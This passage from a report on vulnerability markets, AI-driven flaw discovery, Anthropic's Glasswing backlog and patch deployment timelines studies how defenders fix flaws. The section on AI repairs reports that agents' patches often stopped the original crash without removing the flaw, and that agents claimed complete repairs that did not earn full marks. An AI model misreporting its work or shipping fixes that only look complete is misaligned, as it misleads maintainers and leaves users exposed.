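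Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out a more basic limitation of both figures. The study measured how often secret flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about how often a hostile government finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Nobody can measure that from one side's collection. Ablon also cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. A separate RAND study, using public CVE records, found that flaws in IT infrastructure had an average life of about three years.

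### What rediscovery means for patching

A maker can fix only the flaws it knows about. If flaws last for years and different outsiders rarely find the same ones, most fixes remove flaws that a given attacker did not know about, and most of that attacker's exploits keep working.

Suppose an attacker holds n exploits, each enough to get into the target. Over a year, defenders independently find each flaw with probability r, and the target installs every fix immediately. The chance that the attacker still has at least one working exploit at the end of the year is 1 − rⁿ.

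| Yearly chance that defenders find a given flaw | Attacker with one exploit | Attacker with ten exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

More rediscovery quickly hurts a criminal who has bought a single exploit, but an agency with ten would hardly be affected until defenders were finding nearly all the flaws. By the same logic, Ablon advises the offensive side to keep a few flaws in reserve for each software package.

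The calculation is too pessimistic in treating flaws as if they disappear independently. Ablon's data show that protections introduced around 2007 changed which kinds of memory flaw were worth exploiting, so one change by a maker can disable several exploits at once. But the calculation is also too optimistic, because it leaves out the replacements an attacker can find during the year.

### What cheaper discovery changes

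AI should shorten the life of a zero-day and raise the chance that somebody else finds it. If many people search the same code with similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and defenders are searching on a large scale. D'Antoine calls an exploit a "half-day" if its flaw is still unknown to the software's maker but lies in code that AI models search heavily, so its buyer has to assume that it will not last.

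Attackers benefit from the same fall in cost. The security company Xint tested seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the models could not find the flaw in May, but that finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and it tested the models on only one flaw, which it already knew was there. A real attacker also pays for searches that find nothing, and must then turn the flaw into an exploit.

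The kinds of flaw that AI finds also attract criminals. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports from Google's data that half of AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code remotely. Such flaws were also the most common type in BI.ZONE's data on forum adverts, making up 34% of offers.

Criminals have at least tried to use AI this way. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. It was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. The developer had made a logic error by writing in an exception that the program always trusted. Google considers language models better than conventional scanning tools at spotting such errors.

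Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Most of the evidence it describes is about the writing, such as the script's tutorial-style explanations and invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw. The criminals planned to attack many targets. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered their plan.

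Whether easier discovery helps defenders or attackers more depends largely on how many flaws remain. If a product has few, intensive searching can use them up, shrinking an attacker's stock. If it has very many, each side can keep finding flaws that the other has missed. Ablon acknowledged that RAND's figures could not settle this, because low rediscovery could mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are hard to find.

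Discovery by defenders also protects only those who install the fix. In early 2026, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. Prompt patching would have helped against these attacks, unlike those on Oracle's customers in August 2025. So far, AI discovery of flaws seems to have added more attacks that patching could stop than attacks it could not.

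### What prices can reveal

According to RAND's release, most of an exploit's price reflects scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer, rather than the work of finding the flaw. That makes the price less useful as a measure of security. For example, the compilation describes a sale by the researcher Charlie Miller, reported in 2007. One US agency offered $80,000 for a Linux flaw if the exploit worked on a particular version, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000 for the same flaw.

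A rising price may mean that makers have improved their defences or that buyers have more money. Inside Telecom's *Privatized Cyber Espionage Scandal Shakes US Defense* quotes Operation Zero attributing a price increase for phone exploits to high demand, but a broker would also say this to attract sellers. Richer buyers should lead to more sales and better defences to fewer, so the number of sales would help to separate the two explanations, but outsiders see only a handful of them.

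Falling prices would also be ambiguous. They could mean that discovery has become cheaper, or that buyers will pay less for an exploit that could stop working next month. The difference matters for patching because cheaper discovery lets more attackers in, while a shorter exploit life limits what each attacker can do. D'Antoine expects AI to make the market volatile, with shortages and gluts, but gives no prices. There seems to be no public series of comparable prices for 2026 to show whether this has happened.

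There is even less evidence about flaws in agents. The compilation lists no sale of an exploit for an agent product, and Antipov names no such product as a target. Neither absence means much, because the compilation leaves out bug bounties, where payments for agent flaws would be most likely to appear, and Antipov gives only examples of the less common targets. Google reports that a group called TeamPCP has begun to attack AI software as a way into company networks, so criminals do have some interest in the area.

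If a market in agent exploits develops, flaws in self-hosted frameworks should hold their value longer than flaws in hosted agents, because a provider can fix a hosted agent for every user at once.

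## How a reported flaw becomes a released fix

Once a maker learns of a flaw, someone has to check the report, write a fix and release it. AI has multiplied the number of reports, but people still do most of the work of handling them. The fullest public record of this process comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gives selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws, and it also scans open-source projects. Nearly all the evidence here, too, concerns ordinary software rather than agents.

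### From report to release

A scan produces candidates, which are crashes or merely suspected flaws. In the process that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, then tries to reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, the reviewers reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the software's maintainers.

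The maintainers may disagree with the report, or accept it and still decline to act, as some agent makers have done. Otherwise they find the cause, change the code, test that the new version still works as it should, and release it. Many then publish an advisory that names the affected versions. Some release the fix without one, which makes fixes hard to count.

By long-standing convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days and then publishes them. If a fix comes out sooner, the finder waits about 45 days from its release so that users have time to install it. The deadline discourages makers from ignoring a report indefinitely, but when a maker misses it, attackers learn of the flaw while every user is still exposed.

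### What happened to the Glasswing flaws

Anthropic's update of 22 May 2026 gives these totals for its open-source scans:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked candidates that proved valid | 1,587 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
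| High or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. Measuring those fixes against all 23,019 flaws would be misleading, because maintainers had not heard about most of them. The backlog was larger before the reporting stage. Nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated as serious, and Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws. The 530 reported flaws include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports.

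Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If this average covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, the others will take longer on average, because the quickest repairs finish first.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that software makers had patched almost none of the flaws, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

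The update offered three explanations for the low count. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window. Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that came without an advisory. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

These explanations can be tested against later figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals on a public dashboard.

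| Flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The 90-day window for reports made by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them by November. The shortfall is therefore only partly due to the early date of the first count. About 70% of the early reports were unreviewed, so some of them probably needed no fix.

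Missed fixes may explain a little more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic's work, while the dashboard counts 230. But VulnCheck's total may cover more than the open-source scans, and a CVE identifier doesn't prove a fix exists.

Some sources, including *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), give a much lower number of fixes, 217. This number comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry per finding. The ledger marks 4,866 entries as reported and 217 as fixed. Their sum, 5,083, almost exactly matches the dashboard's total of reported flaws, so the two counts seem to cover the same reports, and about 400 fixed flaws probably still carry the wrong label in the ledger. VulnCheck noticed an error in the ledger that inflates the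 number of entries marked as disclosed. For the same reason, its count of only 15 more flaws fixed by maintainers between September and November is probably too low.

VulnCheck also questions how many of the flaws are worth fixing. Reviewers have confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, and the rate rose even as the ledger's count of duplicates went from 2 to about 1,670. VulnCheck suspects that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, so it measures whether a flaw is real, not whether it is new or important. The duplicates do mean that Anthropic reported the same flaw to some maintainers more than once.

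Reports that skip human review can be much worse. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service that sends unreviewed reports directly to projects that sign up, and recommends it for projects that already keep up with serious reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault. Of the 34 that VulnCheck lists as published, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. This is one project, but it shows how a finder can clear its backlog by leaving maintainers to check the reports.

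Schneier's objection about missing details still applies to Anthropic's partners. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. That total comes from a survey of some of the partners and can't be checked against any public record. The low patch count for the open-source scans now seems less puzzling, because Anthropic had reported only a small share of the candidate flaws to maintainers, who were slow to fix the ones they received.

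### How a backlog grows

Suppose that a project receives 100 valid reports each month and fixes 40. After six months, the number of flaws waiting is

6 × (100 − 40) = 360.

If the maintainers fix flaws in the order they are reported, a flaw reported now will wait nine months. If they fix serious flaws first, and 30 of each month's 100 flaws are serious, they can fix all of those within about a month, and the 360 that are waiting will all be minor. The danger from a backlog therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the severity ratings. In May, reviewers agreed that only 1,094 of the 1,587 valid flaws the model had rated high or critical were that serious, so maintainers who relied on the model's ratings would have spent about a third of their urgent effort on lesser flaws.

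The real backlog has grown in the same way. Between May and November, maintainers each month received roughly 650 reports and released about 100 fixes. The backlog still grew if unreviewed reports are excluded, because the number of reviewed reports rose by 1,395 while the number of fixes rose by 532.

Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this mainly to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who must coordinate with outsiders. Like Mozilla, the provider of a hosted agent can fix the code it wrote itself. Many self-hosted agents run on open-source frameworks, whose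 maintainers are more likely to face a queue like the one Glasswing has produced.

To speed up repairs, Anthropic promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches. TNW (2026) reports a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits may pay for more AI work, but they do not directly give volunteers more time.

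### Whether the backlog is temporary

One reason for hope is that a program contains a finite number of old flaws, so a burst of discovery should eventually run out. Anthropic calls the present an "interim period" and expects developers to use similar models to catch new flaws before release.

In the example above, suppose the project had 600 old flaws. After six months, people have found all of them, and 360 are still waiting for a fix. If new code then adds only 10 flaws a month, the maintainers' 40 fixes shrink the backlog by 30 a month and clear it in another year. But if new code adds 50 a month, more than the maintainers can fix, the backlog keeps growing even though the old flaws have run out.

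The best evidence that undiscovered flaws were running out would be repeated scans of the same projects, with the same model, that found fewer valid flaws each time. It would also help to know whether a stronger model then found many more, and whether the remaining flaws were in old code or recent changes. If the backlog is temporary, the number of reported flaws without a patch should eventually fall too.

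So far there is little sign that flaws are running out. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws as of 8 October, and the dashboard showed 37,966 on 2 November. Anthropic may have added projects to its scans, so the increase doesn't show that any one project has an endless supply of flaws. The evidence from Mozilla is stronger. It found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain many flaws that a later model can find.

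### Shorter deadlines

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will replace the 90-day deadline with shorter ones for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It will aim to publish high and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days on the 30- and 45-day deadlines. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally withhold the full technical details for 30 days.

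A 30-day deadline is reasonable for a repair that takes two weeks if the maintainers can start at once. The project in the example could just about meet that deadline for serious flaws but would miss the 45-day deadline for most others. Publishing an unfixed flaw is also riskier than it used to be, since Madhavapeddy's test suggests that an agent can sometimes build an exploit from a rough description.

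To avoid this, the policy is that Anthropic will try to agree with maintainers on a rate they can sustain before it sends many findings to one project. This protects maintainers from impossible deadlines, but the flaws Anthropic has not yet reported stay secret and unfixed, and an attacker who finds one independently can use it.

### Repairs written by AI

Maintainers could clear a backlog faster if AI also wrote the fixes, and Anthropic's policy is to attach a candidate patch to its reports when its tools produce one. However, it is hard to tell whether a patch is correct. The easiest test is to rerun the original exploit, but a patch can block that exploit without removing the flaw.

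*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes passed data in the wrong form, and another part of the program crashed when it read the data. An agent added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the reported crash. But the compiler still made the same mistake, and similar operations could still make the program read memory it shouldn't.

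Shen and colleagues measured how common this is by giving 11 agents 213 flaws to repair in C and C++ programs. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, because agents may remember published fixes. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches were very similar to the developers' own. In the new test, each patch had to stop the original exploit and many variants of it, give the right output on ordinary inputs and pass the project's tests.

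The best agent, Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of tasks but produced a correct repair in only 59.2%, so about four in ten of the patches that stopped the exploit were wrong. The averages for all 11 agents were 83.1% and 45.3%. For 67 of the tasks, no agent produced a correct repair. Raising the best agent's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its rate of correct repairs only to 61.5%.

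Half of that agent's misleading patches were narrow checks near the crash, like the one in mruby. Other agents sometimes changed too much, and one stopped a crash by deleting the feature that contained it. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so agents would probably do better on typical flaws. But their manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every test left part of the cause in place.

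A real attacker would also study the patch and look for a way around it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems as both attackers and defenders in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They built five software environments around flaws with no public solution, including real, still unpatched flaws that they had reported privately. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair had to keep the software working.

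| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Attacks and repairs had different criteria for success, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure how large either side's advantage is. A clearer result is that no system earned any credit for a repair in two environments, although some earned credit for attacking the same flaws. The researchers chose the environments from their own areas of expertise, so the results may not hold for software in general. In separate cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores.

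Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The third model's small lead in repair could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the patched program still built and the observable crash stopped. This is close to the easy test that often gave misleading results in PatchBench, so the number of complete repairs is probably lower than the number counted as successful.

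Further attacks showed that some repairs were incomplete. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals in which the defender's code did not change and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit succeeded. Some of these intervals included unfinished work, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches.

In a further experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch before responding, as anyone can with an open-source fix. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This is weaker evidence against AI repair than the count suggests, because the attacker also won if the patch broke the software, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one clear case they describe, the attacker read a patch that had stopped the original exploit and then got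 past it. An incomplete patch can be worse than a delay because it shows attackers where the flaw is without removing it.

The agents' own reports were little help in spotting bad repairs. In the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases for which the researchers also had a score. Nine of those repairs earned less than full marks.

AI patches can also introduce new flaws. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 ordinary bug reports and feature requests in Python projects. They counted a new flaw only if at least two of three scanning tools flagged the same file and one of the researchers confirmed the problem. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 flaws, while human developers working on the same issues introduced 12. In one case, the model was asked to strengthen a program's password protection and added a check based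 on an obsolete method that is easy to crack.

These flaws affected only about 0.6% of the issues that Llama worked on, and Llama 3.3 is an old model. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three flaws and the developers introduced two, too few to show a difference between them. On the same set, an agent called OpenHands introduced 44 flaws, but 35 came from three issues, and in at least some of those it had rewritten large parts of the software. Sajadi and colleagues assessed all the AI patches before any human review, so careful maintainers might have caught many of the flaws.

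That review limits how much time AI can save. Writing a patch with AI is already cheap, averaging less than $3 per attempt in PatchBench. Suppose checking a patch takes a maintainer half as long as writing one. If every AI patch were correct, the project that fixes 40 flaws a month could fix 80. If four in ten were wrong and the maintainers had to write those fixes themselves, it could fix only about 44.

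## How long released fixes take to reach running systems

Hundreds of PaperCut servers still lacked a released fix when the attacker's agents reached them. Studies of ordinary software show that such delays are normal, but none covers autonomous agents separately.

### Six steps from release to installation

An organisation that runs the affected software usually has six things to do, and any of them can stall.

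1. Find every machine that runs the affected version. This is hard when nobody remembers a server, a laptop is rarely online or staff have installed the program without telling anyone.
2. Decide which fixes go first. Security staff may not know whether attackers can reach a machine, and the engineers who would do the work have other priorities.
3. Test the fix on a few machines. An old program may depend on behaviour that the fix changes, and some organisations have no spare system to test on.
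4. Schedule the installation. Many organisations change important systems only during agreed maintenance windows. If the window comes once a month, a fix that misses it by a day waits another month.
5. Install the fix and restart. A running program usually keeps the old code in memory until it restarts. Users postpone restarts, and restarting a busy server interrupts everyone who depends on it.
6. Check that the fix is in place. The installation may have failed on some machines, and others may have been off. Without a second scan, the organisation may record the job as finished.

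How long a fix takes to reach a machine depends heavily on the kind of machine. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by the security company Qualys, examines 52 exploited flaws for which the company had full timelines. Half of the affected laptops and other staff devices typically had the fix within 14 days. For servers and network equipment, the median was often several months, such as 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE. Qualys attributes the delays to maintenance windows, the cost of downtime and manual updates. This explanation is plausible, though Qualys has a commercial interest in it because it sells automated patching.

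The slowest machines can take far longer than the typical one to get a fix. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework for Java programs, the median time to a fix was 49 days and the average was 266.

### Verizon's 2026 figures

The broadest measurements come from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which pools data from security companies, investigators and police. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Its patching figures cover vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, the flaws organisations have the most reason to fix. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* puts the sample at more than 13,000 organisations.

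| KEV vulnerabilities | Previous year | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number per organisation | 11 | 16 |

Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws. In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, says that staff are not slacking and that telling them to patch faster no longer helps. The figures fit this explanation, since 38% of 11 flaws and 26% of 16 flaws are both about 4.2. The typical organisation may therefore have fixed about four flaws in each year while its workload grew by 45%. This is only a rough check, because medians and overall percentages cannot strictly be combined in this way.

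The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. They finished about a quarter, so a median over all the flaws would depend on fixes that were still incomplete. The study also ended before the 2026 surge in AI-discovered flaws, so it can't show how organisations are coping with it.

### Survival curves

A survival curve for patching shows what share of the affected machines still lack a fix at each point after its release. Machines that never receive the fix stay in the count. Medical researchers use the same kind of curve to show what share of patients are still alive at each point after a treatment.

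Suppose a company has ten vulnerable servers. It fixes five of them after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 days and never fixes the others. The median over completed fixes is 9 days, but the survival curve, which shows the share of servers still vulnerable, falls to 50% by day 15 and stays there. If the company had never fixed the server it fixed on day 15, the median would have improved to 7.5 days, even though one more server would have stayed open to attack.

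Qualys supplied Verizon with survival curves built from about a billion records, each following one KEV vulnerability on one machine. The table gives the percentage still unfixed, counting from the day CISA added the flaw to the catalog. Each year runs from November to October.

| Days since listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
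| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Organisations left fewer machines unfixed in 2023–24 than in the year before, but left more unfixed again in 2024–25. The median time from detection to completed fix doesn't reflect this increase, because it was 9 days in both years. The average even fell from 32 days to 23.6. Part of that fall may be only because organisations left more of the slow fixes unfinished, which excluded them from the average.

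The curve for 2024–25 is also nearly flat at the end. Between day 280 and day 364, the unfixed share fell from 9.7% to 9.0%, which left about 47 million cases. Qualys suggests that the affected machines are too critical to interrupt, are too old to update or have no clear owner, so most were probably not in a queue to be fixed.

Qualys measures from detection and from the KEV listing, rather than from the day the fix came out. Organisations had already fixed 12.1% of the 2024–25 cases before CISA listed the flaw, so some fixes were available before the listing. The delay from release can therefore be longer than the curves suggest.

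By the end of Qualys's observations, organisations had fixed 91% of the 2024–25 cases, which seems to contradict Verizon's 26%. But Qualys counts single machines, while Verizon counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has dealt with all of its affected machines. Suppose a flaw affects 14 machines and each has a 91% chance of getting the fix. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 14 get it is

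0.91¹⁴ ≈ 27%.

In practice, neglected machines tend to belong to the same organisations, so the match with Verizon's figure is partly luck. Still, even when most machines are patched, most organisations can have at least one unpatched machine that attackers could use to get in.

Pooled figures also give most weight to flaws that affect millions of laptops. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) instead averages by type of product. For nearly every type, it found that more than half of affected machines remained unfixed. Tools for software developers had the highest share of unfixed machines.

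Verizon's researchers suggest that patching may have reached its maximum speed. runZero's *Beyond bugs* quotes their finding that organisations at their best fix 30–40% of cases in the first week after detection. Qualys's data give 37–42% in each of the four years. But the number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million over those years, so organisations were fixing about eight times as many within a week. Qualys reports that the number of organisations grew only modestly, and teams working by hand could hardly have kept up with the growth in cases.

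A likelier explanation is that roughly 40% of cases involve machines that update automatically or on a short schedule, however many flaws there are, and the rest need a person to act. This would also explain why the typical organisation in Verizon's data completed only about four fixes, since somebody has to track down the last few machines for each flaw. If so, more automation should raise the limit.

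The area under a survival curve measures total exposure. For example, 400 machines that stay vulnerable for 100 days add 40,000 machine-days. Qualys calculated this for Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average organisation had about 33,000 machine-days of exposure, of which about 36% came in the month before disclosure, 19% in the next 23 days and 44% later. Faster patching in those 23 days would therefore have directly removed less than a fifth of the total. However, a machine-day during a mass attack is far more dangerous than one in a quiet period.

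### CISA's deadlines

Under the previous directive, US federal agencies generally had two weeks to fix newer KEV vulnerabilities and six months to fix older ones, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. But in an earlier analysis, Tenable found that the government sector took an average of 116 days to fix a Cisco flaw that federal agencies had seven days to fix. The sector probably includes organizations the deadline didn't apply to, but it was still one of the three fastest sectors.

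CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the binding operational directive of 10 June, replaced those rules. Its deadlines depend on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the vulnerability is listed in the KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives them total control of the machine. The directive assigns one of four deadlines to each of the 16 possible combinations.

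| Deadline | Criteria that apply |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Any three, or all four |
| 14 days | KEV listing, alone or with one other; or public exposure with either automation or total control |
| 60 days | Public exposure alone; automation alone; or automation with total control |
| Next major upgrade | None, or total control alone |

A flaw needs to meet only three of the four criteria to fall under the three-day deadline, as The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports and the directive's table confirms. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out that table in full. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* and a law firm's briefing, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), describe only flaws that meet all four.

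A flaw can therefore get a three-day deadline before anyone is known to have exploited it. The PaperCut flaws would have qualified on an exposed server once CISA rated them automatable and capable of giving an attacker total control. Counted from the advisory, the deadline would have been 30 August, the day before the first break-in. Under the old directive, the deadline period would not have begun until CISA listed the flaws as exploited.

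Agencies must also check for an earlier break-in if a flaw is in the KEV catalog, gives an attacker total control, and is either publicly exposed or automatable. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives CISA's recommended timetable, which starts when the flaw enters the catalog. Staff should identify the affected systems within two hours. By the end of the first day, they should copy the evidence held in memory and then install the patch, because patching could involve switching the machine off, which erases its memory. They should spend the second day looking for signs of an intruder and report their findings by the end of the third.

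CISA expects the short deadlines to be manageable because agencies can postpone many other fixes. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell in the three-day tier and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But this is a single agency, and 1% may still be a lot of work, since 10,000 cases would be urgent if a scan found a million. Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

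Agencies must also know which of their machines are exposed. CISA publishes answers to the other three questions for every CVE identifier, but exposure depends on each agency's own network. DePinto and Wang point out in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* that many organisations rely on manually updated inventories and occasional scans. An agency that cannot patch in time can sometimes take the machine off the public internet, which usually extends the deadline.

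Agencies must follow the timelines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use. Certified providers must adopt matching rules by the same date, and those that have not done so by 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. The rules would cover a hosted agent sold to agencies as a certified service. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

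### Bad patches and late patches

A patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. Beattie and colleagues (2002) modelled this risk in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. A patch is riskiest on the day of its release, because nobody has yet found its faults. The risk falls as early users report problems and the maker corrects them. Meanwhile, the risk of an attack on the unpatched system rises. The administrator should install the patch once

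chance of a bad patch × cost of a bad patch < chance of an attack × cost of an attack.

Beattie and colleagues studied 112 patches for flaws from 1999 to 2001. Software makers later revised or withdrew 20 of them (about 18%), though not all 20 would have caused serious trouble. The results suggested that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install a patch.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how badly a fast update can go wrong. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent a new file of detection rules to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The file made the program look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines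 cancelled thousands of flights.

The file carried the main risk of a security patch, although it was not one, because it changed software with deep access to the machine. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not detection files. Sending the file to a small group of machines first would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

An invented example shows how the best delay depends on the chance of a break-in. Suppose a patch has a 3% chance of a serious fault, and each day of use by other people halves the chance that a fault remains undiscovered. Waiting one day lowers the risk of installing a bad patch by 1.5 percentage points, a second day by 0.75, and a third by 0.375. Suppose also that a break-in does ten times as much harm as a bad patch, and that the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 each day. Each day's wait then adds as much expected harm as 0.1 percentage points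 of bad-patch risk. Waiting is worthwhile for four days, because the fourth day lowers the bad-patch risk by about 0.19 points and the fifth by only 0.09.

| Daily chance of a break-in | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 500 | None |

For widely used software on the public internet, the best delay before installing a patch has very probably shrunk since 2002. A ten-day wait would have left a PaperCut server open to attack throughout that campaign. Vendors also learn about severe faults in their updates sooner, as CrowdStrike did, so a long wait is less useful than it was. Waiting a week or two for reports of problems may still be sensible for an important system that outsiders cannot reach. CISA's graded deadlines follow much the same logic.

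Attackers exploited 29 of the 52 flaws in Qualys's sample on or before the day of disclosure, so even instant patching would have come too late to prevent the first attacks. Faster patching could have helped with most of the other 23, because the average organisation finished patching before the first known attack in only about six cases. The WebLogic flaw, for example, had no known exploitation for 71 days, but organisations took an average of 242 days to fix it. The sample is not typical, because it consists of well-documented attacks, and most organisations are not an attacker's first victim. Still, 242 days is far too long a delay for caution about bad patches to explain.

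A higher volume of patches slows their installation because an organisation that installs more patches will encounter more faulty ones, even if each patch is as reliable as before. AI-written patches could make this worse if maintainers release them without careful review, since some agents in PatchBench broke working features while removing a crash.

### Automatic and manual updates

Delaying a patch until other people have found its faults works only if somebody installs it first. Many software makers now arrange this through staged releases, in which they send an update to a small share of users, watch for crashes, and expand the release if nothing goes wrong. This removes much of the risk of automatic updating, as long as the maker can detect a fault and stop the release in time.

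Web browsers are the best-known example of fixes reaching users quickly. Chrome downloads updates in the background and applies them when the user restarts it. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared four browsers' update systems, using the version numbers that browsers send to Google's servers. Within 21 days of a release, 97% of active Chrome users had the new version, against 85% for Firefox, which asked users before updating, 53% for Safari, and 24% for Opera, which at the time required users to reinstall the program. The figures are old, and one of the researchers worked at Google, but the differences are large.

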